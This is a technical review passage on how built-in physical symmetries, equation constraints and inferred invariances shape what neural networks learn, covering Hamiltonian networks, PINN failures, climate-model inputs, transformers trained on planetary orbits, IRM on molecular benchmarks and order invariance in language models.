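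Whatever its weights, the network conserves the energy it has learned, apart from small numerical errors, but this may not be the true energy. Take a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, whose true energy is p²/2 + q²/2, and suppose the network has learned a stiffness of 0.8. If the mass starts at rest at q = 1, the network keeps p²/2 + 0.4q² at 0.4. The true energy is then 0.5 at the start and 0.4 when the mass passes through the centre, so on every swing it falls by a fifth and then returns to its starting value.

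Hamiltonian networks usually predict motion better than Neural ODEs, which output the rates of change of positions and momenta directly. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested which built-in assumption is responsible. Hamiltonian networks conserve a learned energy and are symplectic, which implies that the volume occupied by a set of possible states stays constant over time. Most versions also have second-order structure, in which positions change only through velocity and forces affect only the momentum.

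The test systems were simulated pendulums, some made of rigid links and described by angles, others made of springs and described by ordinary coordinates. Each prediction ran 20 times as long as the training trajectories.

Energy conservation did not explain the Hamiltonian networks' advantage over the Neural ODEs. At equal prediction error, both kinds of network violated conservation of the true energy by about the same amount, and in both the energy error grew roughly linearly with time. Gruver and colleagues show that, for both kinds, if the predicted rates of change are never wrong by more than δ, the energy error after time T is less than T · δ · (the steepest slope of the true energy function H).

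Symplectic motion did not explain it either. The researchers added a penalty for non-symplectic motion to the Neural ODE's loss, and even the best penalty weight barely changed the error on long predictions.

Second-order structure did help. It gives the network the form

dq/dt = v

dv/dt = A(q, v)

so the network has to learn only the acceleration A. With this change, the Neural ODE came much closer to the Hamiltonian network, and on the spring pendulums it matched or slightly beat it. The Hamiltonian network stayed ahead on the rigid pendulums. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the angles, which make the formula for the acceleration much longer than the formula for the energy.

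Building in energy conservation hurt performance when the system did not conserve energy. On pendulums with drag, a Hamiltonian network with no term for outside forces fitted the data badly. On simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain Neural ODEs on every system tested, while Neural ODEs with second-order structure did best. But a plain Neural ODE beat both other models on a pendulum with magnets and on a spinning rotor.

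Second-order structure blocks one kind of false cue. A pendulum moves fastest at the bottom of its swing, so a plain Neural ODE can partly predict how fast the position is changing from the position itself. A second-order network has to use the velocity. This may be why it makes better long predictions, but Gruver and colleagues did not measure what the networks relied on, and they tested each network on the kind of system it had trained on. Their results therefore don't show whether the networks learned different dynamics.

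Even a correct constraint can prevent a good fit. In *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025) trained small networks to add two numbers and divide by √2, a step in a method physicists use to describe systems at coarser scales. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so they forced the weights to treat both alike. With the activation function z + αz², no such weights give the right answer, because the squared terms add up instead of cancelling. An unconstrained network can cancel them by giving its two hidden units opposite signs. The constraint rules out this solution, even though its output doesn't depend on the order of the numbers.

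### Equations in the loss

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position and a time and outputs the state of the system there. Its developer writes the governing equation into the loss:

loss = error in the starting and boundary values + average of (residual)² over chosen points

The residual is the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equation. The basic version uses no examples of correct solutions, so the network has to find the solution from the equation and the starting and boundary values.

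The difficulty is that an equation usually has many solutions, and some of them are trivial. Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems*, illustrate this with

dy/dt = y(1 − y²)

The equation has fixed points at y = 0, 1 and −1, where the right-hand side is zero and so y never changes. Starting from y = 0.01, the true solution moves away from 0, passes 0.5 at about t = 4.1 and is almost exactly 1 by t = 10.

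Suppose a network outputs the correct starting value, 0.01, at all times. Its slope is 0 where the equation requires about 0.01, so its loss is only 0.0001, although its answer at t = 10 is wrong by 99%. A second network that follows the true curve closely, but with a typical residual of 0.02, has a loss of 0.0004. Minimizing the loss would therefore favor the first network. In practice, Rohrhofer and colleagues found that when simulations started close to a fixed point and ran for a long time, the wrong solution could have a lower loss than the network's best approximation to the right one.

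A network can also reach a low loss while violating the equation between the chosen points. Suppose y starts at 0.5 and the loss checks the equation every 0.1 units of time, from t = 0.1 to t = 10. A curve that drops to 0 before the first check and stays there has a loss of zero. It satisfies the equation 99% of the time, but the true solution rises to 1.

Rohrhofer and colleagues also trained PINNs to simulate a frictionless pendulum, which has two fixed points, hanging straight down and balanced upright. They counted a run as successful if its relative error was below 15%. The table gives the success rate over 100 random initializations for each starting angle.

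| Network and simulated time | 25° | 100° | 175° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 2.5 seconds | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Small, 5 seconds | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Small, 7.5 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Large, 2.5 seconds | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Large, 5 seconds | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Large, 7.5 seconds | 49% | 84% | 1% |

Success was least common in long simulations and in those that started near a fixed point. In the small network's 5-second simulations starting at 25°, all 100 pendulums settled towards hanging still, which a frictionless pendulum never does.

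The best-known failure involves the convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β · ∂u/∂x = 0, which describes a starting shape moving at speed β. If the shape starts as sin(x), the solution is sin(x − βt). In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) found errors of almost 100% when β was above 10. The networks were large enough to represent the solution, so the researchers attributed the errors to the equation term making the loss hard to minimize.

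In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with β = 50. The loss fell to 0.013, but the error was still 69%, and training failed from all 2,000 random starts. They traced the failures to rounding in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, which makes the training algorithm stop when its steps become too small to register. When they resumed a failed run in 64-bit arithmetic, the loss fell only slightly further, but the error dropped steeply.

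Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, argue that precision is not the root cause. With 64-bit arithmetic but only 144 points inside the region, a PINN failed again on the wave equation. Its residual was small at those points and large between them, as in the example of the curve that drops to zero. They added a penalty on how steeply the residual changes around each point. The table compares average relative errors:

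| Equation | 32-bit | 64-bit | 64-bit with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 69% | 0.6% | 0.0005% |
| Reaction | 98% | 2.7% | 0.001% |
| Wave | 27% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Allen–Cahn | 97% | 1.6% | 0.01% |

The penalized networks used between 444 and 4,396 points, while the others used more than 10,000. Both explanations may be partly right. On the Allen–Cahn equation, the 32-bit network did as badly at its points as between them, which suggests poor optimization, and higher precision fixed most of the problem.

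Other remedies also target the wrong solutions directly. *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Leiteritz and Pflüger, 2021) changes how the points are sampled and adds a new penalty. *Stabilizing PINNs* (Babic, Rohrhofer and Geiger, 2025) penalizes solutions at unstable fixed points.

These failures resemble what the relocation view describes, because training settles on the easiest function that satisfies the loss. They are not shortcuts in the strict sense, since a PINN has no labels that a false cue could predict. The failed and successful runs used the same correct governing equation, and success depended on how well the developers enforced it.

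### Inputs that stay stable as the climate warms

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are too large to represent individual clouds, so researchers train networks to predict the effect of clouds and other small-scale processes on each cell. A network trained on today's climate has to work in a warmer one.

Enforcing conservation laws does not solve this problem. *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020) tested networks with and without these constraints on a simulation warmed by 4 K, and proposed rescaling the inputs to help the networks generalize. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, report that large errors remain in warmer climates even when a network obeys conservation laws to machine precision.

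Humidity shows why, because air can hold roughly 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, and 8 K of warming raises the limit by about 70%. If the dampest air in the training data holds 20 grams of vapour per kilogram, similar air in the warmer climate holds about 34, more than any value in the training data. Relative humidity, the actual vapour divided by the maximum, stays mostly between 0 and 1 in both climates.

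Beucler and colleagues replaced three inputs in this way. They used relative humidity instead of the amount of vapour, and the buoyancy of a rising plume of air instead of temperature. They rescaled the third input, the heat that evaporation carries up from the surface, using how far the air near the surface is from saturation. They trained networks on a simulated ocean-covered planet 4 K colder than the reference climate and tested them on one 4 K warmer. The errors are mean squared errors in W²/m⁴.

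| Model, trained in the cold climate | Cold climate | Warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, original inputs, with dropout and batch normalization | 205 | 3,225 |
| Network, rescaled inputs | 169 | 422 |

Rescaling the inputs cut the network's error in the warm climate by 80%, leaving it not far above the error of 362 for a network trained in that climate on the original inputs. It barely changed the error in the cold climate, so a developer with only cold data would have seen almost no reason to rescale. Dropout and batch normalization, two standard methods that often help networks generalize, increased the error in the warm climate.

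As training in the cold climate went on, the network's error in the warm climate grew with the original inputs but mostly fell with rescaled inputs.

Beucler and colleagues then estimated how much each input contributed to the predictions, this time for networks trained in the warm climate. With the original inputs, the predicted heating at one height depended on temperature and humidity at nearly every height below the stratosphere. Moisture high up seemed to affect drying lower down. The researchers suspect that the network was using correlations between heights rather than causal relationships. With rescaled inputs, the predictions depended mainly on conditions at nearby heights.

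This meets both parts of the test for prevention, because the network relied on different quantities and did much better on shifted data. But the original network probably failed partly because it had to extrapolate, and a network can fail on 34 grams of vapour without having learned any false cue.

The rescaling works best for the shift it was designed for. When the researchers moved networks from the cold ocean planet to an equally cold planet with continents, rescaling cut the error from 1,098 to 297. When they moved networks in the opposite direction, it raised the error from 247 to 312. The researchers scored individual predictions and did not run the networks inside a climate model, where errors can build up.

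Designers need to know which inputs are stable for each process. *CERA* (2025), which proposes another method for changed climates, leaves out heating by radiation because it is not clear in advance that the same inputs would suit it. It also notes that 4 K of warming is a severe test, and that a model trained on recent decades might only need to handle modest warming.

### Record heat in weather forecasts

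AI weather models are a test of learning without built-in physical laws. Conventional forecasts solve equations of atmospheric motion, which apply whether or not the weather breaks a historical record. Most AI models instead learn from a few decades of past weather, so they might fail on extremes beyond those in their training data.

A global study published earlier in 2026 seemed to confirm this for record-breaking extremes, and it concluded that AI models have a structural limit. *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes that conclusion because the study's models were deterministic, meaning that they gave a single forecast. If a town's record is 40°C, for example, a model might correctly learn that tomorrow's high has a 70% chance of being 38°C and a 30% chance of being 42°C. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 39.2°C, which is below the record even though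 the model has learned the right odds. A fairer test checks the probability that a model gives to breaking the record.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for extreme heat over land. AI models that produce a range of forecasts clearly outperformed the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF in every region and at every lead time tested, and they missed fewer heat records. The result held when the researchers statistically corrected the physics-based forecasts and when they checked the forecasts against weather station data.

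This result favours the scale view, since models that learned from past weather predicted unprecedented heat better than a system built on the equations. It doesn't contradict the climate results, because the two tests differ in difficulty. A heat record exceeds past temperatures in one place, often by a small margin, and similar heat may be common elsewhere in the training data. Beucler and colleagues, by contrast, warmed an entire simulated planet by 8 K.

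### Kepler, Newton and two transformers

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Both accounts predict a planet's path, but only Newton's can predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked which kind of account a transformer learns without built-in physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. It predicted the next position in solar systems it had not seen with an R² above 0.9999.

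They then trained the model further to predict the strength of the force on each planet. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, to express the model's predictions in terms of the two masses and the distance r between them. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

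Vafa and colleagues gave the model the true force at two moments in each test system. This partly addresses a possible objection that a planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass, so no model could work out the strength of the force from the path alone. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its implied law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was wrong too.

In another test, they retrained the model on 100 small datasets in which each label was a simple function of the planets' true state. The model often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state and similar predictions for orbits in very different states. They conclude that it behaves as if it uses separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. They found a related pattern in a model trained on the board game Othello. When they retrained it to output the board, it often produced a wrong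 board that had the same legal next moves as the true one. Its original training had only required it to predict legal moves.

These tests show what a model learns when someone retrains it, which may differ from what it computes when it predicts an orbit. It might calculate forces internally but fail to reuse them. Still, a developer who looked only at the R² would not have known that the model couldn't be adapted to a closely related question.

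Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for weaker assumptions that would be enough to recover it, and added three to an ordinary transformer.

The first was that space is smooth. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the transformer had to learn from data which bins are neighbours. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, which estimates the coordinates from a weighted sum of the network's internal values, they got an R² of 0.86. Using the coordinates as inputs instead of bins removes the problem.

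The second assumption was stability. With continuous coordinates, small errors accumulated until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so the transformer learned to correct these errors. At every dataset size, the transformer trained with the right amount of noise predicted orbits better than the version with binned coordinates.

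These two changes made the predictions more accurate but did not produce Newton's account. The third assumption, that motion depends only on the recent past, did. The researchers imposed it by reducing the number of past positions the transformer could see, then used linear probes to look for the force and for the shape of the ellipse:

| Positions visible | Force, R² | Ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
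| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

When the transformer was given 100 positions, it represented the ellipse almost perfectly, as if it fitted a curve to the past positions and continued it. When it was given only two positions, it represented the force.

Two positions are enough because Newton's law is second-order, the same property that helped the networks of Gruver and colleagues. For a short time step Δt,

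next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² · acceleration

A planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where gravity at that distance also has strength 1, moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of Δt = 0.2. In the next step, it would reach (1.020, 0.199) if it continued in a straight line, but it reaches (0.980, 0.199). The difference of 0.04 towards the sun is Δt² times the acceleration. A transformer given only the last two positions has to supply this correction, and computing the force is the most direct way to get it.

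The ellipse-based (Keplerian) transformer predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately because it could average out noise over many positions. A developer choosing between the two models on accuracy would therefore have picked it.

The evidence for Newtonian dynamics has limits. A probe can show that a network contains a quantity, but not that the network uses it, and each transformer contained a good deal of the other's quantity. The simulated planets also all orbited a sun of the same mass, whereas the sun's mass varied tenfold in the data from Vafa and colleagues. With that data, a transformer would need at least three positions, because two give a planet's velocity but not the strength of the sun's pull.

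Liu and colleagues also did not test either transformer on unfamiliar physics, such as a planet with a massive neighbour. They expect the force-based transformer to do better in such cases but call this speculation. The short context changed what the transformer represented, but nobody has yet shown that it prevents failures under new conditions.

### Why some constraints changed what was learned

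Of the constraints, rescaling the climate inputs and limiting the context to two positions had the clearest effect on what a network learned. Rescaling removed the absolute amount of water vapour, which means something different in a warmer climate, and the short context removed the long history needed to fit an ellipse without relying on forces. In both cases, the designers removed information that they knew the true mechanism does not need.

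Energy conservation and equations in the loss restrict a network's output, but the network can satisfy them by conserving the wrong energy or finding a trivial solution. Adding noise to the training positions improved the orbit predictions, but the model still learned the ellipse rather than a force. The second-order networks are harder to classify. Their structure stops them from using position as a stand-in for velocity, but it would take a test on unfamiliar systems to show whether they learned better dynamics or only fitted familiar systems more closely.

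## Known symmetries and inferred invariances compared on molecular data

The researchers who rescaled the climate inputs and those who built the short-context transformer knew which information to remove. Chemists know to remove a molecule's orientation, but not whether to remove its scaffold. Some scaffolds help a molecule bind to its target, while others are common among known binders only because chemists kept using them. No symmetry distinguishes the two kinds, so on the inferred-invariance view an algorithm such as IRM should distinguish them by comparing environments.

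### Which cues each approach can reach

A built-in symmetry blocks cues that change under the symmetry's transformations, while invariant risk minimization (IRM) blocks cues whose relation to the label varies between environments. With either method, the model can still use any cue that the method does not block.

| Cue | Built-in rotation symmetry | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Blocks it, whatever the training data | Can block it if its relation to the label differs between environments |
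| Scaffold | No effect | Can block it if the same scaffolds appear in several environments with different shares of active molecules |
| Assay or batch | No effect | Can block its traces if they appear in several environments and predict the label differently in each |
| Molecular size | No effect | Can block it if size predicts the label differently in different environments |

An exact invariance can have a very narrow effect. Chemists can draw one molecule in several ways, for example by placing the double bonds of a benzene ring in either of two patterns. *Aligning Molecular Graph Explanations with Chemical Identity via InChIfied Invariants* (2026) reports that commonly used atom and bond features can make a network's predictions depend on the drawing. Features that stay the same across drawings greatly reduced this problem. Performance on the standard tests stayed about the same, so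 it gives no evidence that the networks learned better chemistry.

The conditions in the IRM column are easy to miss. Suppose a developer treats each scaffold as its own environment, and 80% of the molecules with scaffold A are active but only 20% of those with scaffold B. A model could recognise the scaffold and predict a 0.8 or 0.2 probability of activity. Retraining the predictor on either environment alone would not improve it, so the model satisfies IRM's constraint, but its rule is useless for a new scaffold C. A network that can identify the scaffold could also learn a separate rule for each one.

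IRM can likewise reject a hospital token that several hospitals share if their disease rates differ, but it can fail to reject one that is unique to a single hospital. IRM therefore works best when the input doesn't reveal which environment it came from. A molecule's structure reveals its scaffold and size. It reveals less about the assay, the laboratory test that produced the label, although chemists often run similar molecules through the same assay.

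### IRM on new scaffolds

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which training and test data differ in realistic ways. One of them, OGB-MolPCBA, contains 437,929 small molecules, and the task is to predict the results of 128 biological assays. Each scaffold is an environment. The training set contains molecules from the 44,930 most common scaffolds, and the shifted test set contains molecules from 43,793 scaffolds with one molecule each.

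They measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks active molecules above inactive ones. Only 1.4% of the labels are positive, so a random ranking would score about 1.4%. Besides IRM, they tested GroupDRO and CORAL. CORAL penalizes differences between environments in the means and covariances of a network's features.

| Method | Precision on training data | Precision on new scaffolds |
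|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.1% | 27.2% |
| GroupDRO | – | 22.4% |
| CORAL | 20.0% | 17.9% |
| IRM | 15.9% | 15.6% |

IRM performed badly on both familiar and new scaffolds, and was the worst of the four models. But it did almost equally well on the two, as an invariant model should, so a developer who looked only at the gap between training and test performance would have picked it.

Koh and colleagues give two reasons for this result. The first is that the penalties in IRM and CORAL kept the networks from fitting the training data. Weaker penalties worked better, but the networks still underfitted at the chosen settings. Ordinary training fitted the data much better, even with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and usually makes fitting harder.

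The second reason is that these methods need a reasonable number of examples per environment, and the training scaffolds have only 7.8 molecules each on average. The Coloured MNIST calculation shows why this matters. There, the IRMv1 penalty detected colour from gradients of −0.07 and 0.07, while the true gradient for shape was zero. With n examples in an environment, the measured gradient for shape typically misses zero by

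√(0.1875 / n)

where 0.1875 is the variance of the gradient for a single example. With 7.8 examples the typical error is 0.16, more than twice the signal from colour. It takes about 38 examples to bring the error down to 0.07. Averaging over thousands of scaffolds would reduce the noise, but each training step uses only a small sample of them. If a method simply squares these noisy gradients, it can lower the penalty by shrinking all its predictions towards zero, which is one possible route to underfitting.

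IRM also did worse than ordinary training on seven of the other eight datasets Koh and colleagues tested it on. It did better on a set of online comments, where their version of IRM also sampled rare groups more often, and they attribute the gain to that sampling.

In RxRx1, one of the seven, the environments are experimental batches. The task is to identify from a microscope image which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received. Ordinary training reached 29.9% accuracy on new batches, and IRM reached 8.2%. The experimenters had included every treatment in every training batch, so the batch alone can't reveal the treatment. The remaining difficulty was that cells look different from one batch to the next.

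### Assays, scaffolds and sizes

*DrugOOD* (2022) is a broader test of predicting whether a molecule is active, using data from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-discovery experiments. The benchmark divides the same 95,236 molecules into environments by assay, by scaffold or by number of atoms. The table gives AUCs for held-out molecules from the training part of each dataset ("familiar") and for the shifted test set ("new").

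| Environment | Molecules per training environment | Ordinary, familiar | IRM, familiar | Ordinary, new | IRM, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assay | 110 | 0.899 | 0.828 | 0.720 | 0.692 |
| Scaffold | 3 | 0.948 | 0.777 | 0.695 | 0.649 |
| Size | 193 | 0.929 | 0.664 | 0.675 | 0.570 |

IRM did worse than ordinary training in all three cases. CORAL, GroupDRO and DANN, which also encourages similar features across environments, did no better than ordinary training, and Mixup roughly matched it.

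*DrugOOD* suggests two explanations: molecular graphs differ from the images and text for which researchers designed these methods, and many environments contain few molecules. Small environments can't fully explain the results. IRM did worst when environments were defined by molecule size, and these had the most molecules on average, although many of them may still have been small. In a larger and noisier version of the dataset, the average assay had about 19 molecules instead of 72, yet IRM's deficit on new assays shrank from 0.028 to 0.007.

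Underfitting matches the pattern better, because IRM lost more accuracy on new molecules when it lost more on familiar ones. The size test is also unusually demanding because the training set contains the largest molecules and the test set the smallest. Comparing large molecules with slightly smaller ones during training may not show which cues will still work on the smallest. IRM's deficit was smallest on assays, the environment that a molecule's structure reveals least directly, though three cases are too few to establish why.

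All of these models already had some exact invariances. They received each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, without coordinates, so its orientation could not affect their predictions. The order in which the atoms were listed did not affect them either. With ordinary training on OGB-MolPCBA, Koh and colleagues measured a score of 34.4% when they split the molecules at random and 27.2% when they split them by scaffold. The known symmetries did not prevent this drop, and adding IRM made the result on new scaffolds worse.

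### Does careful tuning change the result?

A poor result for IRM might just reflect poor settings, since the best penalty weight depends on the data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both helped propose IRM the year before, studied this problem on images. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, they built a test suite called DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven datasets. They gave every method the same number of random trials to find good settings and repeated the whole study three times.

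They found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the other methods. On four datasets it also exceeded the best published results, by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from using a larger network than most earlier work did. They argue that a method is incomplete unless its designers specify how to choose its settings without access to the test environment.

Tuning is a less likely explanation for the molecular results. Koh and colleagues chose settings using a validation set of scaffolds that appeared in neither the training nor the test data. This should favour methods that work on new scaffolds.

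Two details of DomainBed affect what its results show about IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Coloured MNIST, the environment changes how the images look, such as whether a dog is drawn or photographed, but probably not how they relate to their labels. IRM is meant to detect relations that change between environments, so most of these datasets may give it little to find. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also used random crops, mirror flips and colour changes to train every method on the photographic datasets, so the ordinary-training baseline included several hand-chosen invariances.

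Another of the datasets, Rotated MNIST, tests whether a network can learn a known symmetry from environments. Each environment contains digits rotated by one angle, from 0° to 75° in steps of 15°, and the network trains on five angles and is tested on the sixth. With ordinary training, the network was about 99% accurate when the missing angle lay between two training angles, but 95.6% accurate at 0° and 96.7% at 75°. Varied data taught the network to handle rotation well, though somewhat less well just outside the range of angles it had seen.

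### Searching for the part of the molecule that matters

Scaffolds and assays are convenient to use as environments, but they may not match the variation that matters. Graph invariant learning tries to find the stable part of each molecule directly. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (Shen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes its basic assumption that every graph consists of an invariant subgraph, which determines the label, and an environment subgraph, whose relation to the label can change. In a molecule, the invariant subgraph might be a functional group (a small set of atoms that gives the molecule a chemical property), and the environment subgraph might be its scaffold and side chains.

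Many of these methods learn to separate the two parts, and some create artificial environments by altering the second. Shen and colleagues write the goal as

maximize I(z; y), subject to z being independent of e

Here z is the representation of the invariant part, y is the label, e is the environment, and I(z; y) measures how much information z contains about y.

This constraint differs from IRM's, and it can reject the intended feature. Suppose a functional group causes activity on every scaffold but appears in 80% of molecules with scaffold A and only 20% of those with scaffold B. The group's presence is then correlated with the scaffold, so a representation that encodes the group is not independent of the environment. IRM would accept this representation, because the group predicts activity equally well on both scaffolds. Researchers often replace the constraint with a penalty, which lets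 them give up some independence for better accuracy.

Separating the invariant part of a molecule from its environment is also hard. Shen and colleagues note that environments vary in size, shape and structure, are usually unlabelled, and have no clear boundary with the invariant part. The invariant parts of two classes may differ by a single atom or bond. Their method trains the network to match each molecule to one of several learned prototypes of its class, without modelling environments. They report that it beat existing methods across 11 datasets of molecules and other graphs.

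*Soft causal learning for generalized molecule property prediction* (2025) also reports results that conflict with the earlier benchmarks. On its six shifted datasets, graph methods designed for changing conditions did better than ordinary graph networks. Methods that model the environment did better than those that rely only on finding an invariant part.

These results suggest that methods designed for graphs can succeed where IRM and CORAL failed. But both papers compare their own new methods with older ones, and DomainBed showed how much such comparisons can depend on tuning. An improvement on new scaffolds also doesn't establish that a network has found the right functional group. To test this, researchers would need to change that group while keeping the scaffold fixed, and check whether the prediction changes as it should.

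### Assuming a symmetry until the data contradict it

Mouli and Ribeiro (2021), in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, combine the two approaches. A developer lists symmetries that might hold, such as rotations and colour swaps, and the model is trained to be invariant to all of them except those that conflict with the data. IRM needs at least two environments to learn what to ignore, but this method needs only one because it starts from a list of candidates.

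Mouli and Ribeiro's method relies on the assumption that people collecting data include variation that matters to the label but may leave out variation that doesn't. Most photographs are upright, for example, because turning a picture doesn't change what it shows. If a dataset contains no rotated pictures, the method treats rotation as irrelevant, whereas training on that dataset doesn't determine how an ordinary network treats a rotated picture.

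The researchers divide a network's weights according to which symmetries they are invariant to. A filter covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights. Orbit averaging splits the space of these weights into 3 directions invariant to both quarter turns and colour swaps, 6 invariant only to quarter turns, 6 invariant only to colour swaps, and 12 invariant to neither. A penalty favours the most invariant directions, so the network uses the others only if they improve the fit enough. The researchers choose the strongest penalty that keeps validation accuracy within 5% of the best.

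They tested the method on sequences of ten whole numbers. In three of the four tasks, the training sequences were always sorted, and the test sequences were shuffled in ways that did not change the answer. In the fourth task, counting, order matters, and both training and test sequences came in every order.

| Task | Transformer | Best network with built-in order invariance | Mouli and Ribeiro |
|---|---|---|---|
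| Add all ten numbers | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Count the numbers before the first one below 20 | 100% | 23% | 96% |
| Add all but the first number | 12% | 11% | 42% |
| Subtract the numbers in odd positions from those in even positions | 1% | 1% | 72% |

The transformer did well only when order mattered, and the order-invariant networks did well only when it didn't. The hybrid did well in both cases, but much worse in the third task, where only some reorderings preserved the answer. Its accuracy there was 98% on the sorted validation data and 42% on shuffled sequences, so the failure could not be detected from validation accuracy.

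Results on images were also mixed. On pictures of the digits 3 and 4, the penalty raised accuracy under unfamiliar rotations, flips and colours from 50% to 95%. With all ten digits, where a rotated 6 can look like a 9, it raised accuracy from 12% to 65%.

The hybrid can also allow shortcuts that an exact symmetry blocks. In the earlier toxicity example, a molecule's direction predicts its label perfectly. Suppose its chemistry predicts the label with at most 80% accuracy. Rotation symmetry then appears to conflict with the data, and the rule for choosing the penalty would favour a model that uses direction. This dataset violates the assumption about data collection, but a developer may not know that. Building in the symmetry is safer when it is as certain as rotation. The hybrid makes more sense for symmetries that might be wrong, such as mirror flips in a task where left and right may matter.

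Even a correct invariance can be too narrow. In another of their examples, a network with exact invariance to horizontal shifts had to predict how far a picture had been rotated, regardless of any horizontal shift. It was 100% accurate in training, but only 75% accurate on pictures that were shifted first and then rotated. A quarter turn makes a horizontal shift vertical, and the built-in symmetry did not cover vertical shifts. Networks for molecules avoid this problem if their built-in symmetries combine rotations with shifts in all directions.

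### Why the comparison is uneven

Rotation symmetry is certain and exact, and a designer can build it into a model without any training examples. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) has to infer an unknown rule from samples, sometimes with fewer than ten molecules per environment. Nobody knows in advance whether any rule that is stable across scaffolds also predicts activity well.

The two approaches also face different tests. A rotation-invariant network is guaranteed to give the same answer for a rotated molecule, while IRM is tested on new scaffolds, where symmetry gives no guarantee either. Antoniuk and colleagues found that even the best model in the BOOM benchmark had an average error three times as high on shifted tests as on ordinary ones. IRM's failures therefore don't show that built-in symmetry would have handled the same shifts better.

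Coloured MNIST allows a fairer comparison because both approaches target the same cue, colour. IRMv1's accuracy was about six percentage points below that of a network trained on grey images, though its settings were tuned partly on test data.

Researchers could run a similar test on molecules by aligning them so that orientation, the planted shortcut, agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in another and 10% at test. A rotation-invariant network would ignore orientation even if it trained on only one of these environments. IRM would need both, and its remaining deficit relative to the invariant network would measure how much performance it loses by having to infer a symmetry that chemists already know.

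## Can invariances be built into general-purpose models?

Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, but few changes to a text are as safe. If someone gives a language model ten restaurant reviews and asks which restaurant has the best food, the order of the reviews should not affect the answer. If the same person pastes in ten emails and asks what the group finally agreed, the order may decide the answer. A designer therefore can't build in invariance to document order for every input.

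Similarly, a user's opinion is irrelevant when a model solves a multiplication problem, but the model needs it to write a speech defending that opinion.

Scale alone has not removed shortcut learning. Large vision models still relied on a watermark, and the transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly had not learned a usable law of gravity. Developers have therefore looked for narrower invariances that hold for particular kinds of request. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) lists several kinds of input whose order should not matter: the options in a multiple-choice question, the facts supplied with a question, the premises of a deduction, and the candidate solutions a model has to check.

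### Making order irrelevant by design

Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and use attention to control how much each token draws on the others. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) explains why order affects this process. In a simple version, the attention score between tokens i and j is

score = Q(oᵢ + pᵢ) · K(oⱼ + pⱼ) / √d

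Here o is a token's content, p encodes its position, Q and K are learned transformations, and d is the number of dimensions. Moving an answer option changes its p and therefore its scores. Suppose two options match a question equally well and would each score 2, but the position encoding adds 0.5 to the score of the one that comes first. Softmax then gives 62% of the attention to whichever option comes first and 38% to the other.

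Deleting the position encodings would not be enough, because language models usually also have a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones. The last option can then draw on the first, but not the reverse.

A developer could leave the network unchanged and average its answers over every order of the inputs, as in the orbit average. This is practical for four options, which have 24 orders, but not for ten documents, which have about 3.6 million.

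*Set-LLM* (2025) changes the network instead. It sets every token's position to zero and replaces the causal mask with one that lets all prompt tokens attend to one another. These changes remove all order information, so the model can no longer distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Set-LLM therefore adds a new position encoding and a new mask that restore word order within each option without ordering the options.

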